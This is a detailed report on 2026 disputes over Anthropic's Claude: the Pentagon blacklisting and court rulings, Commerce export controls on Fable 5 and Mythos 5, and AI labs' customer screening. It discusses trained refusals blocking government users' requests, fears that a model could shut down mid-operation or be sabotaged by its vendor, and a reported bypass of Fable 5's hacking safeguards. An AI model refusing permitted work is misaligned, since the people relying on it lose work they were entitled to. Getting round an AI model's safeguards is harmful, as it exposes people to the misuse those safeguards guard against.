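On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended all three measures before her. The injunction restored everyone's legal position as it stood on 27 February, before Trump's post, but left the Defense Department free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went against the government on nearly every claim. The official case for the § 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The department's own rules assigned that assessment to its intelligence under secretary. Michael dated the memo 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation.

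Anthropic's staff testified that the company had no way to do this, and the government stopped arguing that it could. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the department and its cloud providers test each version before they deploy it, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss sabotage. The government also accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than other opaque AI models, so its case rested only on its distrust of the company.

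Lin found that the distrust came largely from Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, and Hegseth had complained in a post about its arrogance and rhetoric. Lin also ruled that Anthropic deserved a hearing before it was blacklisted, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage.

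The government replied that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the department acted only after the company rejected the clause. This is a fair point about timing, but it does not explain why the department needed a public, government-wide ban when it could have ended the contract.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department reviewed and confirmed the designation on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

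On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reasoning began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract permitted Claude's use in an overseas operation, so commanders could not be sure that it would work when they needed it.

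Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. The majority held that the department had punished the company for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions. It also found that prompt notice and a later chance to object were fair enough.

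Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she disagreed about the legal definition of a supply chain risk. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence that Anthropic posed such a risk and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Newsday reported.

The majority's best point is that Claude's training might have led it to decline an order even if Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause. But there was little evidence of harm. The best-documented refusal involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disagreement over the overseas operation began with an Anthropic executive's remark to another software supplier. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the department that the company did not object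 to Claude's use in that operation.

The reasoning also applies to other AI labs. At the May hearing Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description fits every large AI model. All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests. If trained refusals count as manipulation by "any person", a defence secretary could exclude any of these labs.

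### What has happened since

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to rehear the case.

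In California, Lin refused to delay the final order by even seven days. The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit was still open in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

Anthropic has therefore partly won. The Defense Department may bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may do other business with Anthropic. The status of the original deal is less clear. The Clearinghouse says that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but the government's lawyers told Lin that nobody had yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

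### The case for each side

The Pentagon's position rests on who should decide how a country fights. Military officers answer to an elected president and Congress, while a software company answers to its shareholders. Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary of state quoted in the blog post *Anthropic and the DoW*, said the dispute was not about Anthropic's particular conditions. The post describes the objection as one to private companies setting terms for technology embedded in the armed forces.

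The practical objection is just as serious. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous" lack clear boundaries, so an officer could not always know in advance whether a task was allowed. Michael testified that in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander would not want to depend on that call during a missile attack. Contractors also build Claude into their own products, so Anthropic's conditions could extend to systems the department bought from other companies.

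Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions and claimed only the right to decide what it sells. It had tested Claude and thought it unfit to choose human targets, and a manufacturer that knows its product fails in certain conditions should say so. Its objection to surveillance was partly moral. The law lets officials do many things to one person at a time that become far more intrusive when a machine does them to everyone, and Congress has not updated the law to address this. The company also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

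The two positions conflict directly only if the government has no comparable supplier to turn to, so that a company's refusal to sell amounts to a veto. In February 2026 Claude was the only leading AI model known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks (Wildeford, *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*). Hegseth's fear of a veto was therefore reasonable for the months it would take to bring in a rival. But it was a weak reason for a permanent ban, which did nothing to bring in a rival sooner.

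Wildeford thought the Pentagon had a legitimate principle and "a terrible strategy for enforcing it". That seems right, because ending the contract would have protected the principle. The government's best reply is that this would not have removed Claude from other suppliers' products. But Lin noted that Michael's memo never gave this reason and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontractors.

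According to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school, Anthropic had helped persuade Washington that advanced AI was dangerous enough to need strict controls. Officials could then argue that something so powerful should not be left to a private firm.

### Banned and still in demand

The government continued to use Anthropic's services after calling the company a threat. Anthropic said its military work included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Rosen (2026) of Oxford University writes that the Pentagon was reportedly relying heavily on Claude in the war with Iran when the designation arrived. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that a new contract was "very close".

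In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model, and offered it to selected organisations for finding and fixing security flaws. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy the model, according to news reports cited by Lin. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the D.C. Circuit had just left the § 4713 designation in force. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May government lawyers defended the blacklisting while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos.

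A government could want Mythos for checking its own software and keep Claude out of weapons without contradicting itself. But officials never made that distinction to Lin, and Trump's order banned every use. The government still needed Anthropic's services, as it had still needed Blackwater's in Baghdad.

### What the other labs accepted

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was one of four similar deals. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI signed the others, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 heavily redacted pages of records that The Intercept sued to obtain. All four contracts provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information. The labs were therefore development partners, with more influence over the product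 than an ordinary seller has and closer involvement in its use.

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's two concerns, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. The passages it published barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, it added that the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

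The limits in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon mostly restate rules that the government can change. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, so it could loosen the contract's limit by relaxing that policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, argued that OpenAI's wording offered almost no protection. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff.

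Suppose an intelligence office buys the location records of 40 million American phones from a data broker and asks an AI model to work out who attends political meetings.

- Under an "any lawful use" clause, the office's lawyers decide. Agencies have long bought such data without a warrant, so they would probably approve.
- Under OpenAI's wording, the office must not intend domestic surveillance. It could say that it was looking for foreign agents and that the Americans' records were incidental.
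- Under Anthropic's exclusion, the project breaks the contract. But Anthropic cannot see the prompts, so it would find out only if somebody inside the office told it.

OpenAI argued that its real protection was technical, because it would run the model in the cloud with its own safety systems and keep its cleared staff involved. If so, OpenAI accepted weaker wording than Anthropic but kept more practical control. A company that runs the service can interrupt it, so OpenAI also kept more of the power that Michael, in his memo, had feared Anthropic would have. The department therefore seems to have objected less to a supplier having technical control than to a supplier publicly reserving the right to refuse.

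### Can contract terms govern military use?

Contract terms have governed armed contractors fairly well when the buyer wanted them. When the State Department hired guards for its diplomats, it wrote the terms, could monitor the work and had its own reasons to prevent another Nisour Square. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its exclusions as the seller, the Pentagon resented them, and only the Pentagon could see whether anyone followed them.

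Contractual limits like these still have some force. If the department had meant to ignore the two exclusions, it would have had little reason to spend three months trying to remove them. Military lawyers read contracts, and a written prohibition gives a worried officer or an inspector something to cite. But the limits depend on the good faith of the institution they are meant to restrain.

SpaceX had a stronger position over Starlink in Ukraine than Anthropic did in its dispute, because SpaceX could enforce its own limits and had no comparable rival. Hegseth could turn to three other labs that had already signed contracts with his department. The Pentagon eventually paid for control over some of the Starlink dishes, whereas it tried to take control from Anthropic with threats.

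A lab's terms are therefore strongest when it has no close rival, which is also when a government has most reason to object to them. Once rivals accept "any lawful use", the lab that refuses loses the work, and the military uses another model for the same purpose. The result might differ if all the leading labs insisted on the same exclusions. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers had already agreed to "any lawful use".

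A statute would avoid most of these problems. If Congress banned the mass surveillance that Anthropic objected to, the ban would bind the department whichever model it used, and a contract allowing "any lawful use" would not cover that surveillance. Elected representatives would have set the limit, which would answer the Pentagon's main complaint. Inspectors and judges could demand records that no supplier can see.

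## 2025–2026: export controls on AI models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the US government could use Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of it under the export law it also uses against spyware. Commerce had written one earlier rule for AI models but abandoned it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of President Joe Biden's term. The rule capped exports of advanced AI chips to many countries and put the weights of some AI models on the control list for the first time. Controlling weights made the chip caps harder to get around, because a country that cannot buy the chips to train a strong model could otherwise obtain the weights of a finished one.

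The rule covered a model's weights but not its use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bank in Brazil could therefore have kept sending prompts to a model on American servers without anyone needing a licence. Published weights needed no licence either. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that nobody can practically contain weights once they are published.

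In May 2025 President Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the entry for weights as rescinded, while Mayer Brown and Reddie describe a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, exporters could ignore it, so the United States had no working export control on AI models in June 2026.

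### Eighteen days in June 2026

The second attempt began three days after a product launch.

- **9 June.** Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners that used it to find and fix security flaws.
- **12 June.** At 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on one named company at once. Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States, and its own foreign employees counted. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.
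- **26 June.** Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off.
- **30 June.** Commerce ended the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

Commerce often sends is-informed letters, usually to stop a company from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, these letters frequently come before a public rule on the same subject. No earlier letter had cut off every foreigner in the world from a product already in public use.

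Commerce attached conditions when it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

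Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the company's side of the bargain in more detail. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government had thus used a restriction on two models to obtain commitments about future models.

### Two accounts of the danger

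Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Both sides agree that this report prompted the order once the government learned of it, but they dispute how much the bypass let a user do.

The government had reason to worry because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. A complete bypass would have given any Fable 5 customer the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for a few vetted partners. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays his account that officials asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model and turned to export law only when it refused.

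Other officials gave other reasons. One told Axios' *Scoop* that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. A single-source press report suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this concern with the company (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

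Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, the company said the technique had found a few simple, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It tested that claim over the next two weeks, and several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Part of the Amazon report showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

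The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of these tests. But it named the models it had compared, so a rival or a government laboratory could repeat the work, and Commerce has not published any evidence against the results. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, because the head of its export bureau later named CAISI when members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk.

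Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist who works on AI, makes a better case for the government than its officials did. Nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. That would justify a pause of a few days while experts checked the Amazon report.

The bypass is a weaker justification for a ban by nationality. An American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, and the ban covered foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped to repair it. Officials probably banned access by nationality because export law gives the Commerce Department power over dealings with foreigners but no general power to recall a product. The worldwide shutdown gave them roughly what they had originally asked Anthropic for.

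### Which transactions are exports

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's export regulations also let it require a licence where a product might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about those services, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

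Even if the grounds were sound, a licence requirement applies only when somebody exports something. Suppose a lab in San Francisco has received a letter like Anthropic's, and three things happen there on the same day.

1. The lab copies the model's weights to a data centre in Dublin. It has sent the working model out of the country, which is an export in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. Hardly anyone disputes this reading.

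2. An Indian engineer on a work visa opens the weights in the San Francisco office to test a repair. Nothing leaves the building, but the lab may have made a deemed export to India, the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The Harvard Law Review essay thinks that letting a foreigner handle weights probably counts as a release of technology. If the engineer had a green card, no licence would be necessary, because the rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign.

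3. A lawyer in São Paulo asks the model to summarise a contract. Computers in Virginia run the model and send back a page of text. The weights stay where they are. Commerce's letter treated this as an export too, and most of the legal argument is about whether it could.

The second case troubled software companies in 2015, when security researchers objected that American engineers would need a licence to discuss a flaw with foreign colleagues. The burden could be heavier for an AI lab, since many of its researchers are foreign. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on weights would make it very hard for American labs to hire the people they depend on.

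The easing on 26 June allowed Anthropic's foreign engineers to work on Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5, the more guarded version of the same model, so for four days, on paper, they could handle only the less guarded version.

### The lawyer in São Paulo

Commerce's own past guidance is the main difficulty for its reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing that companies still rely on. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them:

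- In 2009 BIS said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of data that a customer produces with it and sends abroad.
- In 2011 it said that such a company does not need deemed export licences for foreign technicians who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it said that letting people use software in the cloud is not an export of the software if they do not download it.

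The last opinion comes closest to describing an AI service. The lawyer in São Paulo uses the model without downloading it. BIS added in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because the technology has to be revealed to somebody. A user who reads a contract summary learns nothing about the model's weights, design or code.

Commerce could argue that unlimited access to a model's answers amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, because foreign labs can use the answers for distillation. A lab that sends millions of prompts and trains its own model on the answers gains some of the original model's ability without ever seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this.

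The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing distillation with the reverse engineering of software. Under the same regulations, the deemed export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source from object code with a great deal of effort. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why laborious distillation should make every prompt one. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users like the lawyer, who are not reconstructing anything, but less so for a foreign lab distilling a model on an industrial scale. A narrower order against such customers would be easier to defend.

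Rozenshtein instead suggests treating a model's answer, rather than the model itself, as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool would fit that definition whether an engineer or an AI model wrote them, and emailing them to Brazil would require a licence.

On this reading, the lab may freely export the contract summary but not the hacking instructions. A ban on all answers would make sense only if the lab's filters could not tell the two apart, so the legal question depends on the factual dispute about Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter did not use this reasoning, however. It named the two models without identifying any controlled item that their answers might help someone build.

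The government had other laws, but they were no better suited to controlling AI models. Sanctions law can cover services as well as goods, and Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using that law to restrict "informational materials", and text from an AI model may well qualify.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The US Congress was already considering a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would give Commerce clearer authority by letting it license remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a different location. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

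Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act wanted to deal with this. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, announced a companion bill in the Senate. McCormick said that the Bureau of Industry and Security "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on chips they reach remotely.

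McCormick's remark weakens Commerce's case because chips and models raise the same legal question. If using a rented chip remotely from Shanghai is not an export under current law, it is hard to treat using a hosted model from São Paulo as one. Mayer Brown similarly argues that the House would have had little reason to pass the bill if Commerce already had the power. That argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, and one chamber's vote does not change what the 2018 Act means.

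The House text would probably have covered the lawyer in São Paulo, if the model itself counts as a controlled item. It would also have required Commerce to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations, the risk they address and their economic effect. Commerce would not have needed the committees' approval. The duty to notify applies to regulations, so it might not cover a private letter to one company.

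The Senate version is narrower, and its definition of cloud infrastructure leaves out too much, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank. An earlier bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new one went to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025 and was still pending at the end of June 2026, so Commerce acted against Anthropic without the power the House had voted to give it.

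### A customer sues

Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, negotiated with Commerce instead of suing it. On 23 June one of its customers, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. The order affected Legion, an American company, because it had staff in Canada.

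Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the 2018 Act, and that Fable 5's output was informational material. It had to frame the case this way because Congress exempted decisions under the Act from most ordinary judicial review. A company challenging an export decision has to show that officials lacked the power to make it or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable.

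Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after the filing, which gave Legion the result it wanted and left little for a judge to stop. No ruling appears to have followed, so whether a reply to a prompt is an export remains unsettled, and Commerce can send another letter on the same theory.

### Complaints about process

Critics objected to how Commerce made the order at least as much as to its legal basis. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

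Commerce had also not consulted the State, Defense and Energy departments, which can normally review companies' applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not require this review, S&P Global (2026) reported. After press reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler denied that a telephone call had prompted the letter and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

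Gregory Meeks, the same committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, called the enforcement ad hoc. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

Many also suspected that Commerce had singled Anthropic out. The department had imposed no such controls on OpenAI, although Anthropic's tests found the same abilities in GPT-5.5. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had blacklisted Anthropic in the spring, publicly celebrated the order. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued that using export controls against a disfavoured firm discredits them.

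The suspicion is reasonable, but officials also pressed Anthropic's main rival, which is some evidence against it. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners because the government had asked it to, though it had not been ordered to. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary testing scheme in the president's order of 2 June. That threat makes the scheme less voluntary in practice.

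The satellite licence, which Commerce also administers, shows how differently the department can work.

| | Satellite licence since 2020 | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the satellite launches | Three days after the model's release |
| Test | Published: can customers already buy equivalent images? | None published |
| Other departments | Defense and State have 21 days to propose extra conditions on the most advanced systems | No review required |
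| Limits on the restriction | Commerce checks that each condition is as narrow as possible, and extra conditions normally end within three years | Covered every foreign person until Commerce lifted it |

Even a shutter control order has to be narrow and brief.

The government would have had different powers over the two models under the satellite test. On Anthropic's evidence, the abilities in the Amazon report resembled a Tier 1 satellite, because customers could already get them from a supplier outside American control. Commerce would therefore have had no power to interrupt the service. Mythos 5 as a whole was closer to Tier 3, because Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government could have asked for temporary conditions on it.

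Hoefer describes the same choice in general terms. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government controls a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based approach, the government controls any model with a dangerous ability, whether or not others have it. Satellite licensing uses the incremental-risk approach, while the June order looks closer to the capability-based one. A capability-based rule could cover nearly every advanced model.

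The first approach is harder to run. An official can compare two satellites by the sharpness of their images, but comparing two AI models takes deep and current knowledge of every rival, including foreign ones. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have this knowledge. Satellites also take so long to build that a licence review need not delay them much, but a bypass can spread online within hours. Commerce could still prepare by publishing technical thresholds in a holding category of its control list, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that every developer would know which models worry the government. Hoefer wants a published standard that links CAISI's test results to particular restrictions.

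### Do export controls need a physical chokepoint?

The R Street Institute objected more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as serial numbers, warehouses and site visits. A cloud service has none of these. People sign up with an email address, nobody asks their nationality, and they can disguise their location with cheap software. An American could also pass a model's answers on to a foreigner.

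The events of 12 June contradict the general claim. Anthropic shut off both models worldwide less than seven hours after it received the letter. A chip exporter cannot do that, because once chips reach a warehouse in Malaysia, an American official has to find them and persuade somebody to hand them over. The developer of a hosted model can refuse any request, so it can block access before or after a sale. This makes the computers that run the model a better chokepoint than a port.

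R Street was right on a narrower point. The order was meant to stop foreigners, but Anthropic could stop them only by stopping everyone. Americans lost a service they were entitled to use, and Legion's lawsuit shows that some had built businesses on it. The control could be applied, but it failed to separate foreigners from Americans.

The easing of 26 June showed that sorting users is possible on a smaller scale. Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5 along with the rest of their staff. Anthropic did not have to check passports because each organisation was responsible for its own staff, much as Ukraine's defence ministry vouched for Starlink dishes. This works for a few dozen power companies and banks, but not for the hundreds of millions of users of a consumer app.

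After the shutdown, European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI, according to Sobhan. R Street predicted that foreign governments would look for other suppliers. Demand for non-American satellites similarly rose after Ukraine lost access to American satellite images in 2025. If customers move to foreign labs, later orders will have less effect because fewer of the people they are meant to stop will be using American models.

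An order like this would have done much less if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June. By 12 June, people in many countries would have been running copies on their own computers. Anthropic could have taken down the download page and withheld later versions, but it could not have recalled or disabled those copies. The export regulations also generally exempt software that its developer has published, so Lutnick might have had no legal basis for requiring a licence.

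Export controls would not reach stolen weights either, since a thief would not apply for a licence. Even a lawful customer can be beyond their reach if the model runs on the customer's own systems. Anthropic could not switch off the version of Claude it had supplied to the Pentagon, and the same would be true of a copy installed for a foreign ministry.

A licence requirement on weights therefore has to come before the first copy leaves, as the Diffusion Rule's did. It also applies only to companies under American law. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could reproduce the one demonstration in the Amazon report, and it stayed available throughout the eighteen days when Fable 5 was switched off.

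## 2026: screening the customers of AI labs

After the Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the end of June 2026, the labs again chose their own customers. Commerce had tried to sort users by nationality alone, while the labs also consider who owns a customer, what work it does and how it uses its accounts.

### Countries and owners

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells access in China or Hong Kong. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it serves and may suspend anyone who uses its API, or offers it to others, outside those countries.

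A company can get around country restrictions by registering a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred organisations controlled by companies in unsupported countries, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any firm more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in those countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer.

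Suppose a company in Hangzhou owns 80 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Jakarta. The Hangzhou company controls the Jakarta firm through the holding company, although multiplying the stakes gives it only 48 per cent, which is below the threshold. Anthropic's broader wording on control would still cover the firm, but only if Anthropic knew about both stakes.

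An Anthropic executive put the cost of the rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers at the time.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had both supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with suspected links to the Chinese military. That list restricts what the Defense Department may buy but does not stop American companies from selling AI services to the firms on it, so the sales were legal, as Il Sole 24 Ore also noted.

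The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI told the newspaper a customer's nationality should not be the only deciding factor. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it believes it can police their use of its models. Google said it offered its tools in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation, but conceded that borders do little to stop a determined user. Alibaba has asked an American court to remove it from the Pentagon's list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious".

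Anthropic's stricter rule did not keep Chinese companies out either. Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reported that the payments company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which founded TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions they used through software that disguises a user's location. Other firms reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries with accounts on Microsoft's cloud. These practices all broke Anthropic's terms, though they reportedly did not violate American or Chinese law.

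Anthropic has responded by looking for signs such as the time zone set on a user's computer. This may expose a careless engineer, but users can change the setting, and Singapore and mainland China keep the same time, so only the name of the zone differs.

OpenAI's policy lets subsidiaries hold accounts in their own names, which makes them easier to monitor than if they used someone else's. In June OpenAI suspended API users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation and reported them to the US government. Anthropic objects that a lawful account also gives the parent company reliable access to the models until someone notices the misuse. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, agrees with Anthropic and wants the most advanced models kept from Chinese firms wherever they log in from.

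### Restricted versions for vetted users

Labs can also sell the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model. Anyone with a paid account can use Fable to look for software flaws, but its filters pass requests to write exploits to a less capable Opus model. Mythos answers such requests, but only approved users can access it. The same division applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

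Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to a small group of approved users, about 40 organisations in April, while OpenAI was offering less restricted models to a wider group of defenders whose identity it had checked, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic was soon expanding access to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026).

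The two approaches have since converged. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Covers only the applicant's own security work |
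| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight controls | 25 users, and the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, checking repairs | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |
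| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research into flaws | The strongest hacking model needs separate approval |

Suppose a small penetration-testing firm wants Anthropic's Red Team Access.

1. Its administrator applies with an email address at the firm's own domain and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number.
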